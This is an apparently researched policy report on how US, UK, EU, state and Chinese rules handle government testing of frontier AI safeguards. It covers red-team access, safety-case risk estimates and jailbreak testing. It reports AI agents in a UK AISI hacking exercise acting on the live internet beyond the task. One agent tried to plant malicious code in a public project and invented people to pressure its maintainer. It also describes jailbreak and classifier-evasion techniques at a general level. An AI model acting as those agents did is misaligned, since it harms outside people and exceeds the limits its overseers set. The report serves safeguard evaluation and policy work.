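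No British law gives UK AISI the power to demand a model. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute tests models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, which give it access before deployment. These agreements cover safeguards more clearly than the US order does. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's current work included testing safeguards.

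A system without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the companies and, as the UK learned in September 2026, of the US government. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving UK AISI access first, although American organisations had tested it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

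Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which is difficult to reconcile with that policy unless US authorities had already reviewed the model.

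The restriction did not last long. In October, Narayan announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. By then the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan was confident about the current models but said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

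An American developer that wants tests in both countries should therefore agree with US officials on which government gets access first before it promises the British a date. Conner considers it an open question whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed legal duties for developers of advanced models. They apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

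A company can estimate how much computing power training will use before it begins, but it cannot know in advance how its model will score on a classified American benchmark. Computing power is, however, a crude measure of danger. De Mooy observes that developers can deliberately stay under a compute threshold, and that cheap additional training can change what a model can do without crossing it.

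Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce any systemic risks found. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Because the Act requires adversarial testing, it covers safeguards, but it does not specify how much effort testers must put in.

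The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories of the safety chapter write two main documents: a general framework for how the company assesses and handles severe risks, and a "Model Report" for each new model that explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations. Under the chapter, those safeguards should withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking. The company must also bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot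 find anyone qualified.

A company must submit its Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report first. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the company can launch the model the same day it submits the report. After launch, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

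The AI Office may also test a model itself. Article 92 allows this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The office can appoint outside experts to do the testing and can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

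These enforcement powers began to apply on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers give the AI Office a legal right to test safeguards against a company's wishes, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. But this right is for investigating particular cases, and the Act doesn't provide for routine government testing before each release.

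### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it uses outside parties to check whether its measures work. When it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and states how far third-party evaluators were involved. It can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The developer must therefore describe its safeguards, but the state does not test them or set a minimum standard for them.

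Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

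New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have made the quality of safeguards a legal condition of release, although developers would still have made the initial judgement. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The main difference for developers is that New York requires them to report safety incidents faster, within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

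### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots open to the public. The provider submits through the regulator's provincial office, and officials can question the company and inspect the service. The measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

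The assessment has published pass marks. A 2024 technical document known as TC260-003 set them, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took over the approach in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, which range from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering them, along with separate banks of questions that the model should refuse and questions that it should answer. It then draws samples:

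- Of at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, 90% must get acceptable answers.
- Of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse 95%.
- Of at least 300 questions that it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%.

The last requirement is a limit on false positives. No published American, British or European rule sets a numerical limit, although overblocking was one of the main complaints about Fable 5's new classifier.

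However, the Chinese assessment is a weak test of whether safeguards can stop serious misuse, such as a skilled attacker getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model could answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass. The test measures average behaviour on prepared questions, many of them about politically sensitive content, while an attacker looks for one technique that works every time. A model vulnerable to a universal jailbreak could meet all three pass marks if nobody used the jailbreak during the test.

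### The rules compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Must or may | What goes to whom | When | Does it cover safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI agreements | May | Model access, to CAISI | Before and after release | Yes in practice; full terms unpublished |
| US: Executive Order 14409 and its framework | May | Access to a covered frontier model, to federal officials | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Not in the order; unknown in the framework |
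| US: September accord | May | Company controls, to an external auditor and a board committee | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026; no date for results | Possibly; audit content unspecified |
| UK: agreements with UK AISI | May | Model access, to UK AISI | Before release | Yes |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Must under the Act; signing the code is optional | Notification to the Commission; Model Report and incident reports to the AI Office, which can also demand access | Model Report by market launch; access on request | Yes |
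| California: SB 53 | Must | Framework and model reports to the public; incident reports to the state | Model report at or before release; incidents usually within 15 days | Yes, by description only |
| New York: RAISE Act | Must, from January 1, 2027 | Published framework; incident reports to the state | Incidents within 72 hours | Yes, by description only |
| China: Interim Measures | Must | Security assessment and algorithm filing, to the internet regulator | Before public launch | Yes, mainly content refusals |

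## Writing the submission: the claim, the threat and the evidence

Before testing a safeguard, the reviewer needs to know what it should stop, which attackers the developer has in mind and what result would count as a failure. Otherwise the test produces a list of successful and failed attacks, which the developer and the reviewer can each interpret as they like. Something close to this happened with Fable 5. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials "improvised" when they feared that people could bypass the model's safeguards.

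Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a compulsory format for submissions. The closest is UK AISI's five principles from February 2025, which come with a template of questions for developers to answer. Following each principle produces a document that a reviewer can read before testing starts.

### The five principles

The first document states what the safeguards must achieve. UK AISI suggests taking a rule from the developer's own policies, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, and rewriting it as a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. Ideally the developer also names the attackers it is considering and the assumptions it makes about them. A claim that is only "our safeguards prevent misuse" is weak because, taken literally, it is false if a single trivial jailbreak works.

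A better claim is narrow enough for a red team to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by UK AISI staff, limits its claim to novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, including access controls and the measures that keep everything up to date. It can withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives two examples of weak plans, from a comparison of what four companies had published about biological misuse. Google DeepMind's report contained almost nothing about its safeguards, not even that it used classifiers to block bad outputs. xAI wrote that it had deployed "filters" without explaining them. The companies may have told government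 testers more than they published, but a tester with only these descriptions could not work out which layer had failed when an attack succeeded.

A company may need more than one plan per model. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting separately on each major way a company offers a model, because the safeguards can differ between customer groups and between platforms. Anthropic, for example, sells one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a single description of its safeguards would be wrong for one of them.

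The third principle covers the evidence that the safeguards work. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or of single parts, tests on existing sets of prompts, and automated attacks. UK AISI considers it important that third parties gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's evidence. A weak submission contains one refusal rate, measured on a public set of prompts by the team that trained the refusals. Clymer and colleagues recommend keeping the test requests away from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise fit the safeguards to the test. They also advise against using red-teamers who own shares in the developer, since they would profit if the model went on sale.

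Even good evidence goes out of date quickly, so the fourth document is a plan for regular reassessment. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026, Anthropic's defensive methods had withstood more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. The next month, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A submission written in January would have needed reassessment within weeks. If a developer promises only to "continue monitoring", the reviewer can't know whether that reassessment would happen. A useful plan sets dates, names the events that trigger an extra test and gives someone the authority to restrict access.

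Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are sufficient, and writes down why. UK AISI sees value in sending this justification to outside parties for criticism and publishing a version with the sensitive parts removed. In a weak justification, the developer describes a lot of testing and then declares the safeguards robust, without making clear what result would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

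### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025 to introduce the paper by Clymer and colleagues, offers a way to write that final justification using a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases have long been used outside AI, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard. A developer whose model is too weak to be dangerous can argue from that alone, which is called an inability case. Clymer and colleagues deal with the harder situation, in which the model could give real help to an attacker and safety depends on the safeguards.

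Their top claim is that the protected model adds no more than a certain amount of expected harm, T, which could be measured in deaths or financial damage per year. The developer sets T before the evaluation by turning the risk levels in its own safety framework into numbers.

The top claim needs support from three others:

- The model can push risk above T only by helping novices along one named route to harm.
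- Risk along that route stays below T as long as the safeguards and the company's procedures remain in place.
- They will remain in place for as long as the model is available.

Experts have to justify the first of these using the results of capability evaluations, and that may be difficult for the strongest current models. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is likely to help experienced criminals as well as beginners.

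The second claim relies on the red team's results. Its members try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains and how long it takes. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the time an attacker would lose to a ban. The result is an estimate, E(r), of the time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

An "uplift model" then turns this time into risk, using the formula

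R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is their chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the added risk, which the developer compares with T.

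The safeguards affect only p(t). Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the model has safeguards. If an unprotected model gives a novice Q useful answers a day, r answers take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, and the novice then has the same chance of success as they would have had after r/Q days without safeguards. Under these assumptions, safeguards work by delaying novices, which reduces risk because some people give up before they finish.

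### A worked example

Two of the paper's assumptions largely determine how long the delay is. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes up the remaining time, and that the developer patches newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours. A jailbreak therefore yields about three useful answers before it stops working.

The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a novice needs 90 answers, which would take 30 days with an unprotected model. With daily patching, the novice needs 30 different jailbreaks. If the red team's results suggest that each takes two days to find, the safeguards add 60 days and the whole attempt takes 90.

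Suppose also that 20 novices try each year, that one in ten of those who get all 90 answers succeeds, and that nobody succeeds without the model. Each success causes $100 million of damage, and the developer has set T at $20 million a year. Half of the novices would keep going for 30 days, 45% for 36 days and 5% for 90 days.

| Case | Length of attempt | Novices who persist | Successes per year | Expected damage per year | Compared with T ($20 million) |
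|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 days | 50% | 1.0 | $100 million | Above |
| Patching after 1 day | 90 days | 5% | 0.1 | $10 million | Below |
| Patching after 10 days | 36 days | 45% | 0.9 | $90 million | Above |
| Patching after 1 day, more patient novices | 90 days | 15% | 0.3 | $30 million | Above |

With daily patching, expected damage is half of T and the developer can release the model. If patching takes ten days, each jailbreak yields 30 answers, so three jailbreaks are enough and the safeguards add only six days. Expected damage rises to four and a half times T, even though jailbreaks are no easier to find.

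Daily patching is an ambitious assumption. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to bring Fable 5 back, including the time for government tests. A developer also can't patch a jailbreak it never notices, so a novice who found a universal jailbreak and kept it secret wouldn't need to find another.

Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards, caused by the release of a universal jailbreak that the developer cannot fix. In their example, risk takes three months to climb above T because novices need time to carry out their plans. The safety case holds because the developer has committed to correcting the deployment within one month of identifying the danger, if necessary by restricting access to the model. Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and the three months depend on the inputs to their simulation.

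The conclusion changes if the harm takes days instead of months. An attacker who started when the jailbreak appeared and needed ten days would finish almost three weeks before the developer's deadline. The uplift model would not count this attack, because it defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make for harms that happen quickly or need only a few requests, and they leave the quick harms as an open question.

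This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, the focus of the June order. The paper's assumptions suit a novice who would need months of laboratory work to make a pathogen. They suit a computer attack much less well, particularly when the model can do most of the work. A developer submitting safeguards against hacking can use the same argument structure, but it probably needs to show that it can stop an attack within hours.

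### How much weight expert guesses can bear

The main objection to the uplift model is that many of its inputs are guesses. Experts have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist, how often they would succeed without AI and how much damage a success would do. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so there is little history to check these estimates against. Changing an estimate can change the conclusion. The last row of the table has the same red-team results as the second row, but it assumes that 15% of novices, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days. Under that assumption, the AI model is too dangerous to release.

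Some people doubt that the calculation adds anything. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned a similar method that asks experts about a cyberattack's chance of success at individual steps. The commenter guessed that it would be more accurate to show experts what the model can do and ask them directly for the annual risk.

Clymer and colleagues call their own version a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that a developer can choose its inputs so that any errors overstate the risk. They also acknowledge that choosing every input this way would make the model "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. They do not think every submission needs the calculation, because experts can judge the risk without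 it when getting past the safeguards clearly takes more time than the AI's answers would save.

Their answer is more convincing as a defence of the method than of any particular result. A reviewer who distrusts the 5% in the example can work out that the case fails if more than 10% of novices would persist for 90 days, and can ask the developer for evidence on this. A single expert estimate of the annual risk would be much harder to question. But when reasonable inputs can make the case either pass or fail, as they can here, the final figure can't settle whether the model should go on sale.

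### The American draft guidance

The US government has guidance covering much of the same ground, but only as a draft. In January 2025, CAISI, under its original name, released the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) (NIST AI 800-1). Comments were due by March 15, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). NIST appears not to have issued a final version since. The draft was always voluntary, and it cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

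The NIST draft is still useful as a checklist. Its seven objectives run from identifying how people might misuse a model to disclosing how the company manages that risk, and they include protecting the model against theft. For most practices, NIST lists the records that would show a company had followed them.

One of these records is a "threat profile", which identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks needed to cause the harm, and the tasks the model would help with. NIST also wants developers to compare the model with the tools that attackers already have, so that they measure only the risk the model adds. Anthropic published its comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models only after the dispute had begun, when officials had reason to see it as a defence. If Anthropic had included the comparison in a submission, officials would have had a baseline before the launch.

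For safeguards, NIST gives the most detail on red-teaming. For each exercise, the developer records the risk it addressed, the goal it gave the team, the members' expertise, and the time, resources and access they had. The developer also summarizes the results, including the team's own interpretation, and should make clear what the team did not know about how the safeguards worked. With these details, a reviewer can tell whether "no universal jailbreak found" is the result of two days' work by employees or two months' work by specialists.

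The developer also prepares concrete steps to take if later measurements show that its safeguards are inadequate. These steps resemble the procedures in the example safety case, though NIST does not set a deadline for taking them.

The draft is least helpful on what counts as adequate. NIST recommends that a developer explain why its measures are sufficient and consider the risk in light of "organizational risk tolerances", so each company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept. Two companies with identical models and test results could both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about release. NIST acknowledged that safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle" and that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate in real conditions.

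### What the international network agreed

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) might be a place to settle these questions. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to the science of evaluation. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026).

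The guidance covers automated evaluations, which mostly test capability and use software, often another AI model, to grade the answers. The network explicitly excluded safeguard testing, red-teaming and the interpretation of results.

Some of its advice carries over anyway. Evaluators should decide why they are testing and define what they are measuring before they start. They should score every model by the same criteria and record any changes they make to the test along the way, with the effect of each. A safeguard submission that followed these rules would be easier to compare with later ones.

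UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes members' separate writing on problems that affect safeguards. The French institute recommends that evaluators first establish which decision a test will inform and what results would change it. In a paper on openness, the Canadian institute argues for sharing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding sensitive details such as insights into jailbreaks. A developer may therefore need two versions of its submission, a full one for the agency and a shorter one for the public.

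According to UK AISI, the network's members had still not agreed in February on how to test a whole AI system rather than just a model. This matters for testing safeguards because classifiers and account bans are outside the main model. Singapore's institute has since published a discussion of the problem. The network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. UK AISI's account of the network's plans does not mention safeguards.

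### How strong is strong enough

No agreed standard exists for how well a safeguard must work before a developer can release a dangerous model. UK AISI's principles cover how to make the argument, and Clymer and colleagues let the developer set T. GovAI writes that there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. China's pass marks apply to prepared questions, not to determined attackers.

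Experts also haven't agreed on more basic matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the available protections in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) but does not recommend a best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. Capability tests are somewhat further along. In *STREAM* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for how companies report chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, industry and elsewhere. GovAI recommends standard reporting for safeguards too, including how easily people can bypass them, how the model performs when they do, and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

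*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) sets out the Minimal Standard for Safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI, which requires reasonable, state-of-the-art protection against a fixed set of readily accessible jailbreaks. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several frontier models fail it, which makes it a useful first check for a reviewer. However, a pass shows only that a model resists attacks that are already easy to find, and a skilled attacker would look for a new one.

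GovAI has sketched a more ambitious scheme of "safeguard levels", which it describes as preliminary. The scheme would combine results from all the protections around a model, including access controls and monitoring after release, and judge whether they are adequate against particular kinds of attacker. The requirements would rise as models became more helpful to someone making a biological weapon. In October 2026, UK AISI set out its view of the technical practices that developers most urgently need, and it plans to work with industry to develop them, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

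In the meantime, a developer and an agency can agree on a threshold for a single submission and write it down before testing. For example, they could specify that a team of specialists with 200 hours should get useful answers to no more than five of 50 harmful requests. The threshold would be partly arbitrary, and another agency might choose a different one, but neither side could change it after seeing the results without the other noticing.

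## What access the evaluators need

A threshold such as five useful answers in 200 hours means little until the developer and the agency agree on what the testers can see, because typing into the public app is a different test from attacking the system while reading a classifier's scores. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described the access they had given CAISI and UK AISI, which in both cases was far more than an attacker would have. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

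### What each kind of access reveals

A tester might disguise a request for help growing a dangerous pathogen and send it to the product that ordinary customers use. If the product refuses, the tester knows that this wording fails but can't tell whether the main model declined or a classifier blocked the request.

Testers still need the finished product, because some weaknesses exist only in the way its parts fit together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that testing the whole system was especially useful, as UK AISI found routes by which harmful content could pass in or out undetected. But testing this way is slow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how fast customers can send requests may prevent a tester from collecting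 enough answers for reliable statistics. The paper is about capability evaluations, but most of its points apply to safeguards too.

If a model refuses a request, a tester can send the same request to a version without safeguards and see what the model would have said. If the answer is wrong, the safeguards blocked nothing dangerous, and if it is right, the tester can use it as a reference for scoring whatever a jailbreak later extracts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could build an attack against the unprotected model and then adapt it to each added defence.

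Evaluators who can switch individual safeguards on and off can tell which one blocks a given request. If a disguised request succeeds with the classifier off and fails with it on, the product depends on the classifier to block that request, and the refusal training adds little. OpenAI let UK AISI test parts of its system in this way. It also turned off account bans, so the testers could continue after triggering alarms that would eventually get an ordinary user banned.

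Live classifier scores help testers find successful attacks faster. Suppose a classifier blocks anything above 0.50, and three rewordings of a request score 0.93, 0.71 and 0.55. A customer would see only three refusals, but a tester with the scores could see that the rewordings were getting closer to passing. Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' live scores directly.

However, a score alone doesn't show why a monitor reached its verdict. Some of OpenAI's safety monitors are models that reason in text before deciding, and OpenAI let UK AISI read that reasoning. If a monitor wrote that it accepted the user's claim to be teaching a biosafety course, the tester would know to develop that part of the disguise.

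Design documents help testers decide where to look for weaknesses. Anthropic shared details of its safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. Without the policy, a tester who extracts a page of microbiology may not know whether the company would count it as a failure.

Engineers can answer questions that the documents don't answer, and they can change the system while the test is running. OpenAI's staff met UK AISI roughly once a week and built custom configurations in response to its findings. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. Anthropic kept channels open for daily communication during critical phases.

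This help makes a safeguard look weaker than it would to an outsider. OpenAI acknowledges that UK AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for a malicious user to find. Towards the end of the work, building a universal attack on OpenAI's full system triggered many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. Testers can count those flags even with bans turned off, so developers should ask them to record the flags each attack triggered as well as whether it worked.

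### How deep the access should go

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, which they think match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers. It can include versions without refusal training, or with the classifiers off.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as classifier responses or the probability the model gives to each next word.
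- White-box access opens up the whole system. Evaluators can examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it and test the classifiers separately from it.

By these definitions, the classifier scores that Anthropic provided count as grey-box access. Neither company reported giving the government testers full access to a model's internals.

White-box access would allow stronger attacks, because testers could calculate which changes to a request lower the classifier's score instead of guessing. It also carries the greatest risk of a leak. For a safeguard meant to stop novices, grey-box access is probably enough, since it already gives testers a large advantage over them. White-box access is easier to justify when the threat is a well-funded group that might steal the classifier and study it for as long as it likes.

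### What the 2026 agreements add

The main addition in the agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 is the ability to test in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

Classified testing could improve the tests by letting government experts base their requests on knowledge of weapons and foreign hacking groups that they can't type into a company's ordinary product. But it may weaken the cooperation that worked well in 2025. An engineer without a security clearance might learn only that an attack succeeded, without seeing the request or the answer, and would struggle to fix the cause. A developer that expects classified testing should arrange clearances for some of its safeguard engineers well before the model is ready.

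### Whether 30 days is enough

The 30 days available under the June order include about 21 working days. That is close to the EU code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations, and more time than AI companies have usually given evaluators recently. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests.

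UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards ran from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. Finding a weakness can be quick. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. Repairing weaknesses and repeatedly attacking the repairs takes up the rest of the time.

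Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time, because a tester who can see scores needs fewer attempts. More documents help less, since testers need time to read them. A better solution is to start work before the 30 days begin. OpenAI and UK AISI chose not to tie their work to a single launch, so the testers already knew the safeguards when each new model arrived. Testers won't have that familiarity when a developer submits for the first time, and 30 days may be too short.

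### Whether the tested version is the one that ships

Models and safeguards keep changing during a test. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the company eventually releases. For example, the company might change only a classifier's blocking threshold, raising it from 0.50 to 0.70 before launch because customers complained about false positives. The red team would then have tested a stricter product than the one on sale.

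Some differences between the tested and deployed systems are intentional. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The test therefore provides no evidence about the safeguards customers encounter.

Repairs made late in the testing period are harder to check. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described what companies do with its findings: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". A company's report that it has fixed a bypass is weaker evidence than a failed second attack by the people who found it. In July 2025, OpenAI took one business day or less to repair two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's account does not mention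 a retest by CAISI. If a repair like that arrives on day 29 of a 30-day testing period, the product may ship with a fix that only the developer has checked.

Safeguards may change between testing and launch, but a developer can reduce this problem with fairly simple records. It can give the testers a list of the exact model version, classifier versions, cutoffs and hidden instructions they are attacking, and a second list at launch with every change marked. It can also agree to make no changes in the last few days of testing, so that the testers can rerun their successful attacks on the version that will ship.

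### Who pays for the computing

Automated attacks use a lot of computing. The British red team extracted instructions for making anthrax from one chatbot after a custom program sent it thousands of questions and prompts. UK AISI and the security company Irregular showed that evaluators also need large budgets of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) to see what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

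CAISI has less money than its British counterpart, UK AISI. The Indian Express puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million, while UK AISI has £360 million in government funding, although the two figures may not cover the same period. CAISI therefore probably depends on developers for much of its computing power. Anthropic promised in June to provide some but did not say how much.

It makes sense for the developer to pay for the testing, since it profits from the model, but paying also lets it limit how much the testers can do. A safeguard that withstands 2,000 automated attacks might fail after 200,000. The developer and the agency should therefore agree on the token budget and the hours before testing starts, and the agency should report the token budget with the results.

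### Leaks and custody

Access that helps evaluators would also help a thief, who could use a list of unfixed jailbreaks, for example, to bypass a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the word probabilities it returns, and that those who review several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

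Developers usually protect the model by keeping it on their own servers and letting testers reach it through a controlled connection. The developer can issue accounts that expire automatically, give each tester only the access their task requires, and log everything testers do. For the most sensitive documents, it can offer a reading room on its own premises. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that keep each side's secrets from the other, could eventually allow deeper access, but they still need to become more efficient, and they require all parties to be online at the same time.

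Models without safeguards need the tightest control, because a dishonest tester could use one to carry out a real attack. The agency usually has only a login, which the developer can revoke. For classified testing, the agency might need its own copy of the model, because secure government networks often have no connection to a developer's servers. The developer would then depend on the agency to protect the model from theft.

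The agent under test can also leak information. UK AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and told it to learn all it could about its situation. Even with almost all outside network access blocked, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the person running it and pieced together a timeline of the institute's research. An agency that tests rival companies' models on shared systems has to make sure one company's agent can't learn about work done for another.

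### Sharing with allied governments

A developer that submits a system to one government for testing may in effect be submitting it to two. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share research findings and model access. NIST says CAISI partnered with UK AISI in its 2025 work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

Sharing findings saves effort and brings in more expertise, but it also lets more people know about a bypass before it is fixed. These people may include intelligence services, since UK AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies. A developer should therefore ask each agency who will receive its findings, and whether that will happen before or after the fix.

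The sharing also depends on the White House. In September, its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, according to ITPro. The administration wanted to be sure that American models were secure before partners received them, Business Standard reports.

### When test agents act outside the test

In late July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took harmful action against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

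In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

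The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, to match what a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. The institute had judged this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise.

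Accidents of this kind have also happened outside UK AISI. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

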